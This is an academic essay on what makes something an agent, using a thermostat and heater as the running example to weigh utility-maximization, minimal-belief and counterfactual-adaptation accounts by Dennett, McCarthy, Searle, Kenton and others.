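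Utility accounts also leave out how a system represents its beliefs. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, even though each claim is true exactly when the other is. Utility accounts attribute beliefs only on the basis of whether behavior is consistent with them, so they cannot distinguish these two beliefs. The distinction matters for explaining delays and mistakes, which depend on how a system gets from one thought to another.

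### Utilities over final temperature

In the heater example, all four deterministic policies still maximize some utility function even if we ban utility functions that mention the system's own actions. The ban rules out wanting the switch to be off when the room is cold, which sounds contrived, but it allows wanting the room to be cold, which is an ordinary goal.

In this example, utility depends only on the final temperature. The thermostat policy always ends at comfortable. The other policies each end at one of two temperatures with equal chance. "Always on" ends at comfortable or hot, "always off" at cold or comfortable, and the reversed policy at cold or hot. For each of four rankings of the temperatures, the table gives sample utilities for cold, comfortable and hot, in that order, and the expected utility of each policy.

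| Ranking | Utilities | Thermostat | Always on | Always off | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable is best | 0, 1, 0 | **1** | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Hotter is better | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | **1½** | ½ | 1 |
| Colder is better | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | ½ | **1½** | 1 |
| Comfortable is worst | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | **1** |

Each policy beats the other three on one of the rankings. It also beats every policy that involves chance, since those are mixtures of the four. This is because the model has only two choices, which are between cold and comfortable in a cold room and between comfortable and hot in a comfortable room. A utility function can rank each pair in either order, whatever the order of the other pair, so there is a utility function for each of the four combinations.

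Utility functions that use a coarser description of the outcome do exclude some policies. Suppose utility depends only on whether the room ends up comfortable, with $a$ for comfortable and $b$ for either of the other temperatures. The thermostat's expected utility is $a$, the reversed policy's is $b$, and "always on" and "always off" both get $\tfrac12(a+b)$. The thermostat is uniquely optimal if $a>b$, the reversed policy is uniquely optimal if $b>a$, and "always on" and "always off" are optimal only under indifference, when $a=b$. A test that allowed only this kind of utility function and ruled out indifference would therefore fail "always on" and "always off" but pass the thermostat and also the reversed policy, because it reliably makes the room uncomfortable.

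This success depends on having picked the right two categories. If utility may depend only on whether the room ends up hot, "always on" and the reversed policy tie for first place when hot is good, and the other two tie when hot is bad. All four policies then maximize a utility function that isn't constant, and none is uniquely optimal. Somebody has to choose comfort as the criterion, because the behavior doesn't determine it.

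The test also assumes that the system knows what its switch does. If the observer can attribute false beliefs, as McGregor and colleagues allow, all four policies fit the desire for a comfortable room. The reversed policy suits a system that believes "off" supplies heat and "on" doesn't. "Always on" suits one that believes a comfortable room will turn cold without heating. "Always off" suits one that believes a cold room will warm up by itself and that the heater would make it too hot. Restricting the goals therefore achieves little unless the beliefs are also restricted.

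### What the axioms of expected utility exclude

Defenders of the utility account can reply to the charge of vacuity with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Preferences fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if they obey certain axioms. Some preferences break the axioms and therefore don't fit, which seems to refute the charge.

Theorems of this kind are called representation theorems, because they show when a utility function can represent somebody's preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences among lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four axioms as follows:

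- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is preferable.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

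*There are no coherence theorems* stresses that the theorem is an "if and only if" statement, so anyone whose preferences violate even one axiom is not an expected utility maximizer.

Suppose someone would rather toss a coin between a cold room and a hot one than have either for certain. This preference violates independence. The expected utility of the toss is halfway between the utilities of cold and hot, so it can't be greater than both, and no utility function over temperatures can represent this person's preferences.

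Even choices that involve no chance can rule out every utility function over final temperature. If the heater example had a third situation, in which the operator chose directly between cold and hot, there would be eight patterns of choice, with two options in each of three situations. Six of them correspond to the six ways of ranking three temperatures. The other two are circular, such as choosing comfortable over cold, hot over comfortable, and cold over hot, so no utility function over final temperature fits them. All four policies in the original model fit a utility function because the operator never had to choose between cold and hot, which made a circular pattern impossible.

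Shah answers that this depends on what counts as an outcome. The theorem doesn't require outcomes to be temperatures. They can be complete histories, including what the system observed and did, so "cold, after turning down hot" is a different outcome from "cold, after turning down comfortable". Each of the three situations then has two outcomes that appear in no other situation. A utility function can rank each pair either way, so some utility function fits each of the eight patterns. The same method works for the coin toss between cold and hot. Assigning a utility of 1 to any history in which the operator tossed the coin, and 0 to any other, makes the toss the best choice.

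Shah adds that in a world without chance, most of the axioms have nothing to apply to, and only transitivity still matters. An observer sees the system bring about one history, and ranking that history above all others is enough to satisfy transitivity.

Shah was arguing against the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI system must pursue goals because its behavior would otherwise break the axioms. The argument shows only that the axioms can't establish this by themselves. Such systems could still pursue goals, and Shah accepts that people may well build ones that do.

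It also leaves the theorem intact. The axioms still constrain preferences among lotteries over histories, but few of those preferences can show up in behavior. Nobody can offer the operator a coin toss whose prize is "cold, after turning down hot", because the operator gets that outcome only by turning down hot. As McGregor and colleagues point out, the theorem takes a ranking of lotteries as given, whereas an observer of behavior has to infer preferences and beliefs together, and each is hard to infer without the other. Utilities inferred from behavior are therefore far less definite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale, while a single policy can fit very different goals and beliefs.

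Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the related point, in defense of coherence arguments, that they constrain behavior in combination with the preferences a system actually has. Someone who goes from cold to comfortable to hot and back to cold, paying a little each time, is making a mistake if they care only about temperature, but not if they enjoy the trip. Because the behavior is the same in both cases, an observer could tell them apart only by knowing the person's preferences.

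If outcomes are whole histories, every deterministic policy maximizes some utility function. Restricting outcomes to snapshots of the world, with no record of how it got there, would let the theorem rule out some behavior again, but it would also exclude many real goals. A marathon runner wants to reach the finish line by running 42 kilometers, and a utility function over final positions treats that as equivalent to arriving by taxi.

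### Rewards that depend only on the latest step

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward, a number it receives at each step. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest step (the current state, the action, and perhaps the next state). Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are some tasks no Markov reward can express.

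A simple example is a grid in which the task is always to move in the same direction. Any direction will do, so there are four acceptable policies, but no Markov reward ranks those four above all others. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards (2024)* explains why. For any Markov reward, each state has a set of optimal actions, and a policy is optimal if and only if it always picks an action from the current state's set. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal in every square. A policy that goes left in some squares and up in others must then be optimal too, even though the task forbids it. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

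The heater example contains a case of this. Take the task "switch on for exactly one of the two starting temperatures", which the thermostat and the reversed policy perform and the other two don't. Between them, the thermostat and the reversed policy give each output once in each starting state, and so do "always on" and "always off". Whatever the utilities are, the two pairs must have the same total:

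$$V_{\text{thermostat}} + V_{\text{reversed}} = V_{\text{always on}} + V_{\text{always off}}.$$

A utility function can make any one of the four policies the only optimal one, but it can't make both the thermostat and the reversed policy optimal without making the other two optimal as well, because the two pairs have the same total utility. This is true even if utility depends on the complete history, because a history in this model has only one starting temperature and one output.

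This limits what utility functions can express, but it does little to answer the objection that the utility account is vacuous. Abel and colleagues' examples mostly concern sets of policies, whereas a critic needs a reward for only one policy to show that a particular system is a maximizer. If the system's action depends only on the current state, the critic can apply the indicator utility at each step, giving a reward of 1 for the action the system takes in that state and 0 for any other. The exception is a policy that differs from another only in a state the system never reaches, which Abel and colleagues include among their inexpressible tasks.

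A Markov reward cannot always single out a policy that depends on the past. Consider a heater that switches on and off in alternate minutes, whatever the temperature. If the state is just the temperature, the heater sometimes turns on and sometimes turns off in the same state. Both actions would have to be optimal there, so the policy fits only rewards under which the switch's position makes no difference. If the state also includes the switch's last position, the heater takes only one action in each state, and some reward makes its policy the only optimal one. Again, the result depends on how much detail the state description includes.

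Inexpressible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small artificial worlds, most with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each variation. In nearly every variation, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the policies within a set became less alike.

Bowling and colleagues showed that the four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. The construction is trivial, since the reward for each step is just the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, and these amounts add up to the utility of the whole history. Guaranteeing a Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. In its simplest form, it requires that if two histories are equally likely and an extra step must be added to the start of one of them, neither choice is preferred to the other.

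The preferences of someone who wants exactly one hour of heating a day, at any time, violate this axiom. Suppose the two histories are an evening with an hour of heating and an evening without, and the extra step is an hour of heating in the morning. If the extra hour comes before the unheated evening, the day has one hour of heating whichever history occurs. If it comes before the heated evening instead, the day has either two hours or none. The first arrangement always satisfies the goal and the second never does. The goal is easy to understand, but no Markov reward expresses it unless the state includes a record of the day's heating.

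Bowling and colleagues also object to defining goals by behavior. If a goal is just a policy, or a ranking of policies, then intelligence consists only of carrying the policy out, and they think it must involve more than that. They prefer to state goals as preferences over histories before specifying any environment, so that the system still has to work out how to achieve them. The system doesn't have to do this with an indicator utility, which already specifies the behavior.

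## The view that thermostats are agents of a minimal kind

One can accept that thermostats are agents instead of repairing a definition that counts them as agents. On this view, a thermostat is an agent with very few beliefs and a single goal. The best-known arguments for the view concern beliefs and goals more than the word "agent". They bear on agency because the standard theory explains actions by beliefs and desires, so anything that had both and acted on them would plausibly be an agent.

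### Three beliefs and one goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) considers a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too warm, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about who won the battle of Waterloo, about its own beliefs, or even about whether the heat is on.

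McCarthy holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He concedes that nobody needs beliefs to understand a simple thermostat and that ascribing beliefs to one is partly a provocation. He uses the example because a thermostat is simple enough to show clearly what an ascription involves.

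The beliefs ascribed to a machine should be consistent and change sensibly as new input arrives, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. Ascribing fewer beliefs is better, so a stone that just lies there gets none. Complexity is not the deciding factor, since McCarthy finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, which is much more complex than a thermostat.

As the heater example showed, a single policy can fit very different combinations of goals and beliefs. McCarthy answers this problem with an analogy to code-breaking. Someone who finds a cipher that turns a long coded message into sensible text can be confident that it is the right one, because two different ciphers almost never both work unless the message is very short. McCarthy likewise expects that two different combinations of beliefs and goals will almost never both fit a system of practical interest.

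In the heater example, though, the thermostat's policy is only two bits long, which is too short to settle whether it wants a comfortable room or wants an uncomfortable one and is mistaken about the switch.

### Prediction as the test

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance relies on what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the time it shows. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, being a believer is nothing more than having behavior that the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously".

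The rule about what a system ought to believe resolves the ambiguity over which beliefs and desires to attribute to the thermostat. Under this rule, one attributes mostly true beliefs to it, and therefore the desire for a comfortable room. One can then predict that the thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it "believes" the room is warm enough.

Dennett also anticipates the objection that his account is vacuous. One could describe a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew it would, and the beliefs and desires were made up to match. Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance adds no predictive power.

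An engineer can predict a thermostat's behavior without the intentional stance. Dennett agrees, and says the stance is mainly a crutch here for people who don't know how the device works. But if not needing the stance disqualified thermostats, it might disqualify people as well, since imaginary Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a human body would not need it to predict us.

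Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless finger movements or vocal sounds, and the market will react the same way to all of them. Calculating the physics of one order doesn't reveal what it has in common with the others. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

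Dennett grants a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs but argues that they have little content. Attached to other equipment, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. Suppose it also had an eye that could recognize shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the task of buying its own fuel. Each addition would leave fewer other uses for the mechanism, until its beliefs could hardly be about anything but heat and this room. Dennett sees "no magic moment" in the transition from the thermostat to a system that really represents its world.

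This is the best argument for a *minimal* agent, but it doesn't show that a thermostat is an agent. The lack of a sharp boundary between agents and non-agents doesn't make a thermostat an agent, just as the lack of a sharp boundary between bald and hairy men doesn't make a bald man hairy. Dennett's definition also requires voluminous predictions, while the intentional stance yields only one kind of prediction about a thermostat, repeatedly.

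### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, denies that a thermostat, "the hunk of metal on the wall", has any beliefs. People say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, but Searle considers this a metaphor. Tools serve our purposes, so we find it natural to talk as if they had purposes too.

Searle thinks McCarthy's claim, taken literally, would ruin the science of mind, which aims to find out what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. He argues that this science starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. He adds that the distinction can't depend on the observer, because then anyone could treat hurricanes as having minds and people as having none.

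Searle admits that he asserts this without argument. He objects that the account includes too much, and he treats the judgment about the example as not open to dispute. He does point out that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and that a thermostat has nothing of the kind. This is a good reason to deny that thermostats have beliefs in exactly the sense that people do. It is a weaker reason to deny that they have the three bare beliefs McCarthy attributes to them, especially as McCarthy doesn't suppose that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold".

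McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that the view attributes beliefs only to systems about which somebody's knowledge is best expressed in that way, which excludes telephones, light switches and calculators. Thermostats sometimes qualify. For instance, one can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. McCarthy compares including thermostats to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody needs a number system to count a set with one member or none, but a theory of number has to cover these simple cases too.

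The reply answers the complaint that minds would be everywhere, but it makes belief depend on the observer. The child's knowledge of the thermostat is best expressed by attributing beliefs to it, while the engineer's is not. Dennett finds it intolerable that something could be a believer to one observer but not to a cleverer one. The comparison with numbers is also incomplete, because McCarthy would need to show that including thermostats simplifies a theory of belief the way including 0 simplifies the rules of arithmetic.

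Searle's objection is about minds, so someone who defines agents by what they control can agree that a thermostat has no mind and still call it an agent.

### As-if agents

McGregor and colleagues study what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, and take no position on whether a "true" agent must meet further conditions. A system is an as-if agent, relative to a formal theory of rationality, if its effects on its surroundings roughly match the decisions the theory would recommend for some set of beliefs and goals. They argue that even if thermostats lack something important, as the skeptics claim, a theory should explain in what sense thermostats behave like agents.

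They also ask whether an attribution can stay consistent over time. The beliefs that an observer attributes at one moment should lead to those attributed at the next by something like Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. McGregor and colleagues prove that this is always possible for systems without limits on memory, but the beliefs come out rather strange. The reason is that the system can't sense whether it has already succeeded. At any moment,

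$$P(\text{ever succeeds}) = P(\text{already has}) + P(\text{has not yet}) \times P(\text{will later} \mid \text{has not yet}).$$

The system's next actions can affect only the last factor, which covers the cases where it has not yet succeeded. A system that acts optimally therefore acts as if it were certain that it had failed so far. If each attempt works three times in four, an observer would think after two attempts that the system had already succeeded with probability 15/16, but under the belief attributed to the system, that probability is zero.

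There is always another attribution, with the same chances of success, under which the beliefs follow Bayes' rule in the ordinary way. The observer therefore partly decides which beliefs a system has, and McGregor and colleagues count this as a strength of their approach. But requiring consistency over time doesn't narrow down which systems count as agents. Every policy is optimal for some goal and environment, so a heater that is always off is an as-if agent too.

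According to Conant and Ashby, nothing can regulate a system well without modeling it, but many artificial systems perform well without any apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that whenever a system can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its senses. The observer imposes this model from outside, and it may be trivial. This fits the minimal view well, since a thermostat does regulate and its beliefs have almost no content.

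### Four choices behind a verdict

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a thermostat, or anything else, is an agent without first making certain choices, and they do not defend the thermostat's agency. They call a full set of these choices a reference frame. Their definition of an agent, taken largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and coauthors, has four conditions. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

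The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is often unclear. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network, including the random number generator, or around only the last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is optimal.

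Judging whether something is the source of its own actions requires a model of what causes what. A bird is the source of its flapping, for example, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. But Kenton and colleagues, who developed a method for finding agents in causal models, acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the model contains.

Goals are too easy to find. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having that goal, and a rock can count as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. Dismissing such goals as meaningless requires another principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of usefulness.

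Abel and colleagues cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who remarked in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the question is what it adapts to. The thermostat in the heater example adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, because its switch follows the temperature, but not if only a change of policy counts, because its policy is fixed.

Abel and colleagues add that any policy can be understood as adaptive or not, depending on which changes count. Even the heater that is always on can be understood as adaptive. In a cold room it does what the thermostat policy prescribes, and in a comfortable room it does what the reversed policy prescribes. If we treat those two policies as the heater's possible behaviors, it changes its behavior every time the temperature changes.

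Abel and colleagues offer a purely philosophical argument, and say that they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof. Even if judging each condition requires a choice, the final verdict need not vary with that choice. A system that fails the same condition under every choice is not an agent in any frame, and one that passes all four under every choice is an agent in all of them. Abel and colleagues claim that the conditions are frame-dependent for "many" or "nearly all" systems, except that for the source of action they claim only that some such cases exist. Without a proof, these claims show that a verdict requires a frame, but not that changing the frame would change every verdict.

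### Relative or arbitrary

Kagan and colleagues object to this view in a footnote. They argue that if agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, it is a property of a perspective and can't be an objective feature of a system.

The example of velocity shows that this conclusion does not follow. A car that passes a lamppost at 60 kilometers an hour has a velocity of −40 relative to a train going the same way at 100. Both figures are objectively correct. Subtracting the train's velocity from the first gives the second, and the difference in velocity between two cars is the same whether it is measured relative to the lamppost or the train.

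Abel and colleagues have no such conversion rule for agency, and they identify nothing that stays the same in every frame. Their choices also seem to be of two kinds. Moving the boundary changes the inputs and outputs, and so changes the policy, much as changing frames changes a velocity. Deciding what counts as a goal or as adapting changes only what people call the policy. A man of 180 centimeters is tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, but his height is the same. Similarly, people who disagree about whether the thermostat adapts can still agree that its switch follows the temperature and that its policy is fixed.

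Tsiokos's measure of agency also requires an observer to choose what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look. Tsiokos denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", arguing that the choices are part of specifying what one is studying and that comparisons between systems are fair as long as the choices match.

The framework that Kagan and colleagues propose also has this problem. They sort systems by how they process information so that their measure doesn't depend on outward behavior. But they put "classical on/off thermostats" in the lowest class, of systems without memory, and "Bang Bang" thermostats in the class above, though "bang bang" is another name for on/off control. Perhaps the difference is that some thermostats, like McCarthy's, leave the heat as it was within a certain temperature range and so carry a trace of the past. Even so, someone has to decide whether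 that trace counts as memory.

Frame-dependence is a serious problem only if every frame is as good as any other, and Abel and colleagues do call the choices arbitrary. In that case the minimal view would be vacuous, since under some frames rocks would have goals and a heater that is always on would count as adapting. They also mention choosing frames for their predictive or explanatory power, which would avoid this problem.

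*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) offers an objective standard of this sort. A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a complete record, even if nobody ever finds that description. The website Geometry Matters illustrates this with six increasingly noisy images, each 65 kilobytes uncompressed. The cleanest compresses to 1 kilobyte, while the noisiest doesn't compress at all because it has no pattern to exploit.

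The heater example passes this test. Someone who knows how the switch affects the temperature can record each day in two bits, one for the starting temperature and one for the switch. Anyone who also knows the policy needs only the starting temperature. Specifying one of the four policies costs two bits, so a record of $n$ days takes

$$2+n \text{ bits instead of } 2n,$$

which is shorter from the third day on. A switch that followed coin tosses would allow no such saving. The regularity in the thermostat's behavior is therefore real, whoever is looking.

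But "always on", "always off" and the reversed policy can be compressed exactly as much. Compression shows that there is a pattern, but not that it involves belief and desire, since "on if cold, otherwise off" is as short as "it wants the room to be comfortable". *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's account is, and proposes that a short program should also be able to compute the interpretation of the physical system. That requirement would count against far-fetched descriptions, such as the one on which a heater that is always on keeps changing its behavior, but it would not favor desires over a plain rule.

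### What the label predicts

For a single thermostat of known construction, a wiring diagram and some physics predict everything that attributing beliefs and a goal to it would predict. They also predict what the attribution can't, such as what happens when the metal strip melts.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* explains why animals differ from thermostats. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and it is not credible that one chemical explanation covers all of these cases and no others. Saying that the animal wants food identifies what they have in common. By that standard, attributing a goal to a thermostat with a metal strip adds nothing, because the strip bends in the same way every time.

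McCarthy would reply that the three beliefs and the goal apply to thermostats as a class. Some thermostats use a metal strip and others a microchip, so no single wiring diagram covers them all, but someone who knows only the beliefs and the goal can predict what any of them will do.

The beliefs also describe a thermostat's current state, which a wiring diagram doesn't. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, the upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat might have been mistaken about the water. The actual cause was a stuck valve. McCarthy would say that a thermostat still knows the room is cold after someone cuts its wires to the furnace, because saying so directs the repairer to the wires rather than the sensor.

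The description "a feedback controller with a set point of 20 degrees" has the same advantages over a wiring diagram. It covers every kind of thermostat, and saying that the sensor reads too low gives the same diagnosis as saying that the thermostat is mistaken. Calling a thermostat a minimal agent therefore leads to the same predictions as calling it a controller, but it may also lead a child to expect the thermostat to notice the candle.

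## The view that an agent must adapt when its actions have different effects

One can add a condition to the control account that thermostats do not meet, rather than accept them as minimal agents. In the main proposal, Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This counterfactual adaptation differs from ordinary feedback. A thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but to count as an agent it would also have to change its policy if the heater began to work differently.

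A firm that sets its price to maximize profit meets the condition. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably charge a different price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet it. If the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size and water would run past it.

The rock is a problem for any definition based only on what a system does. It reduces the flow as much as possible, so it can count as having that goal under a utility account. Removing it would let the water through, so it also passes the removal test, as the bottle cap did. Kenton and colleagues call such a system accidentally optimal. They raise the same objection to a 2018 proposal by Laurent Orseau and others, under which a system is an agent if attributing an objective to it greatly shortens the description of its behavior. They add that this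 proposal fails in very simple settings, where the policy is already too short to compress. The heater example, with its two-bit policies, is such a setting.

### Changing a mechanism

To make the definition testable, Kenton and colleagues distinguish object-level variables from mechanism variables. An object-level variable, such as which way a mouse turns, takes a value on a particular occasion. Its mechanism variable determines how that variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism behind the mouse's turns is the mouse's policy.

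In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it moves right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is

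$$0.75\times 0.9 + 0.25\times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 for a mouse that chooses left.

Shoving the mouse to the left once is an intervention on an object-level variable. It changes where the mouse ends up after it has chosen. Moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left is an intervention on a mechanism. This change applies to every trial, so the mouse can learn about it and choose differently.

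| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance the cheese is on the right | Success if the mouse chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | **0.70** | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | **0.70** |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | **0.70** |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | **0.70** | 0.30 |

If $p$ is the chance of moving as chosen and $q$ the chance that the cheese is on the right, the advantage of choosing to go right over left is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. This changes sign only when $p$ or $q$ crosses one half. If the ice gets a little worse and $p$ falls to 0.6, right is still better, by 0.58 to 0.42, so a mouse that keeps choosing right has not failed to adapt. An experimenter therefore has to choose changes large enough to make a different policy best.

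The procedure for finding agents varies one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which other mechanisms respond. If moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy, the mouse's choice may be a decision. To check, the experimenter cuts the choice off from its effects, for instance by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the cheese, so if its policy still changes when the cheese moves, it changes for some other reason. Suppose an electrician damages a thermostat while rewiring the heater, and it sticks at "off". Its policy has changed, but it would have stuck even if its switch no longer affected the room, so this change doesn't count as a decision.

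A similar check separates what an agent wants from what it uses to get it. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds every decision and every goal, with no false positives, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every intervention, and only decisions may respond to a mechanism in the way just described. The second assumption is close to the definition, so the theorem shows only that the procedure works when everything is either a perfect optimizer or something that never adapts. It is not independent evidence that whatever adapts is an agent. The proof also assumes that separate agents have separate goals. When a person and a robot share one utility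 function, the procedure identifies them as a single agent.

### Swapping the effects of the switch

In the heater example, the obvious intervention is to swap the switch's effects, so that "off" raises the temperature by one level and "on" leaves it unchanged. The thermostat then leaves a cold room cold and makes a comfortable room hot.

| Policy | Chance of a comfortable room, original switch | Chance of a comfortable room, swapped switch |
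|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 0 |
| Always on | ½ | ½ |
| Always off | ½ | ½ |
| Reversed | 0 | 1 |

The best policy has become the worst, and the reversed policy is now the best. If a policy switches on with probability $p$ in a cold room and $q$ in a comfortable one, its chance of a comfortable outcome is

$$\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12(1-q)\ \text{ before the swap and }\ \tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12 q\ \text{ after it.}$$

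Any policy's scores on the two versions of the switch add up to 1, so a system that can't change its policy averages ½. By this measure, the thermostat does no better than a heater that is always off. A system that adapts can score 1 on both versions.

The swap also helps against vacuity. With four deterministic policies before it and four after, there are 16 combinations. A system that has a goal concerning the final temperature, knows what the switch does, and isn't indifferent between any two temperatures must reverse its output after the swap, both in a cold room and in a comfortable one. Only four of the 16 combinations do that. In one of the four, the system switches from always on to always off, as it would if it preferred higher temperatures. A system that keeps the same policy maximizes a utility function over final temperature only if the function assigns all three temperatures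 the same value, and every policy maximizes that function. An indicator utility for the thermostat's outputs would still fit, but it doesn't depend on what those outputs do to the room.

Levine makes a similar change by wiring a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat calls for more output, which lowers the temperature further. The proportional heater described earlier could shrink a gap of 8 degrees to 4 and then 2. If the same signal drove a cooler of equal strength, the gap would grow to 12 and then 18. The feedback has changed from negative to positive although the thermostat is the same, so the negative feedback was a property of the thermostat and heater together. Levine concludes that a thermostat pursues its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed.

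### Designers and trained policies

Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, because the combination adapts. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

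Under this definition, a rock and the plumber who chose it to block a pipe are together an agent, because the plumber would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe. The same is true of a bottle cap and the company that makes it. These cases do not make the definition too broad, because only the combination counts as an agent. The people in it do all the adapting, and they are already considered agents. This defence works less well for a reflex that evolved by natural selection, because the adapting part is then evolution, and few people would call a knee jerk and its evolutionary history an agent.

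A system trained by reinforcement learning usually keeps the same policy after training ends, even if its actions come to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally isn't. This standard is severe, since a program that beat every human at chess would fail it if it couldn't cope with a change in how the bishop moves.

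Some fixed policies cope with changes, because a policy can depend on the whole history. A heater with one extra bit of memory could follow the thermostat policy until the room ends up uncomfortable, then follow the reversed policy, and change back after the next failure. If somebody swaps the wires before the first day, it fails once and succeeds every day after that. This heater's policy never changed if a policy is a rule for every possible history, but it changed on the second day if each day is a separate trial with its own policy. Kenton and colleagues treat trials separately and measure a policy after learning has settled, so this heater passes their test. Whether a system adapts therefore depends partly on where the observer thinks one trial ends and the next begins.

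### Which variables to include

Kenton and colleagues show how much the choice of variables matters using a model of a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is the goal. If the modeler leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the modeler instead leaves out whether the readings are correct, the thermometer becomes the goal. Kenton and colleagues don't consider these results contradictory. Leaving out the blueprint makes the designer's choice part of the mechanism that produces the thermometer.

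A thermostat can count as a decision in the same way. Suppose a landlord replaces any thermostat that doesn't suit the heater. In a model containing only the switch and the temperature, the switch's policy would change whenever the heater does, so the switch would count as a decision. In a model that also included the landlord, the decision would be the landlord's choice of thermostat.

Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. Some learning systems have one part that chooses actions and another that predicts how much reward they will bring. Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different goals in a detailed model of such a system, but one agent in a coarser model. They advise modelers to include the aspects of the world that concern them, and to use only variables that somebody could measure and alter. More than one good model may remain after this advice has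 ruled out the bad ones.

### Whether the system finds out

A person who doesn't know that somebody has swapped the wires will go on using the switch as before, just like a thermostat. The test is therefore fair only if the system can find out about the change, as the mouse does over repeated trials. We can tell a person about the change, but it is hard to say what would count as telling a thermostat. None of its inputs carries information about the wiring, and adding such an input and a way to use it would make the thermostat a different device.

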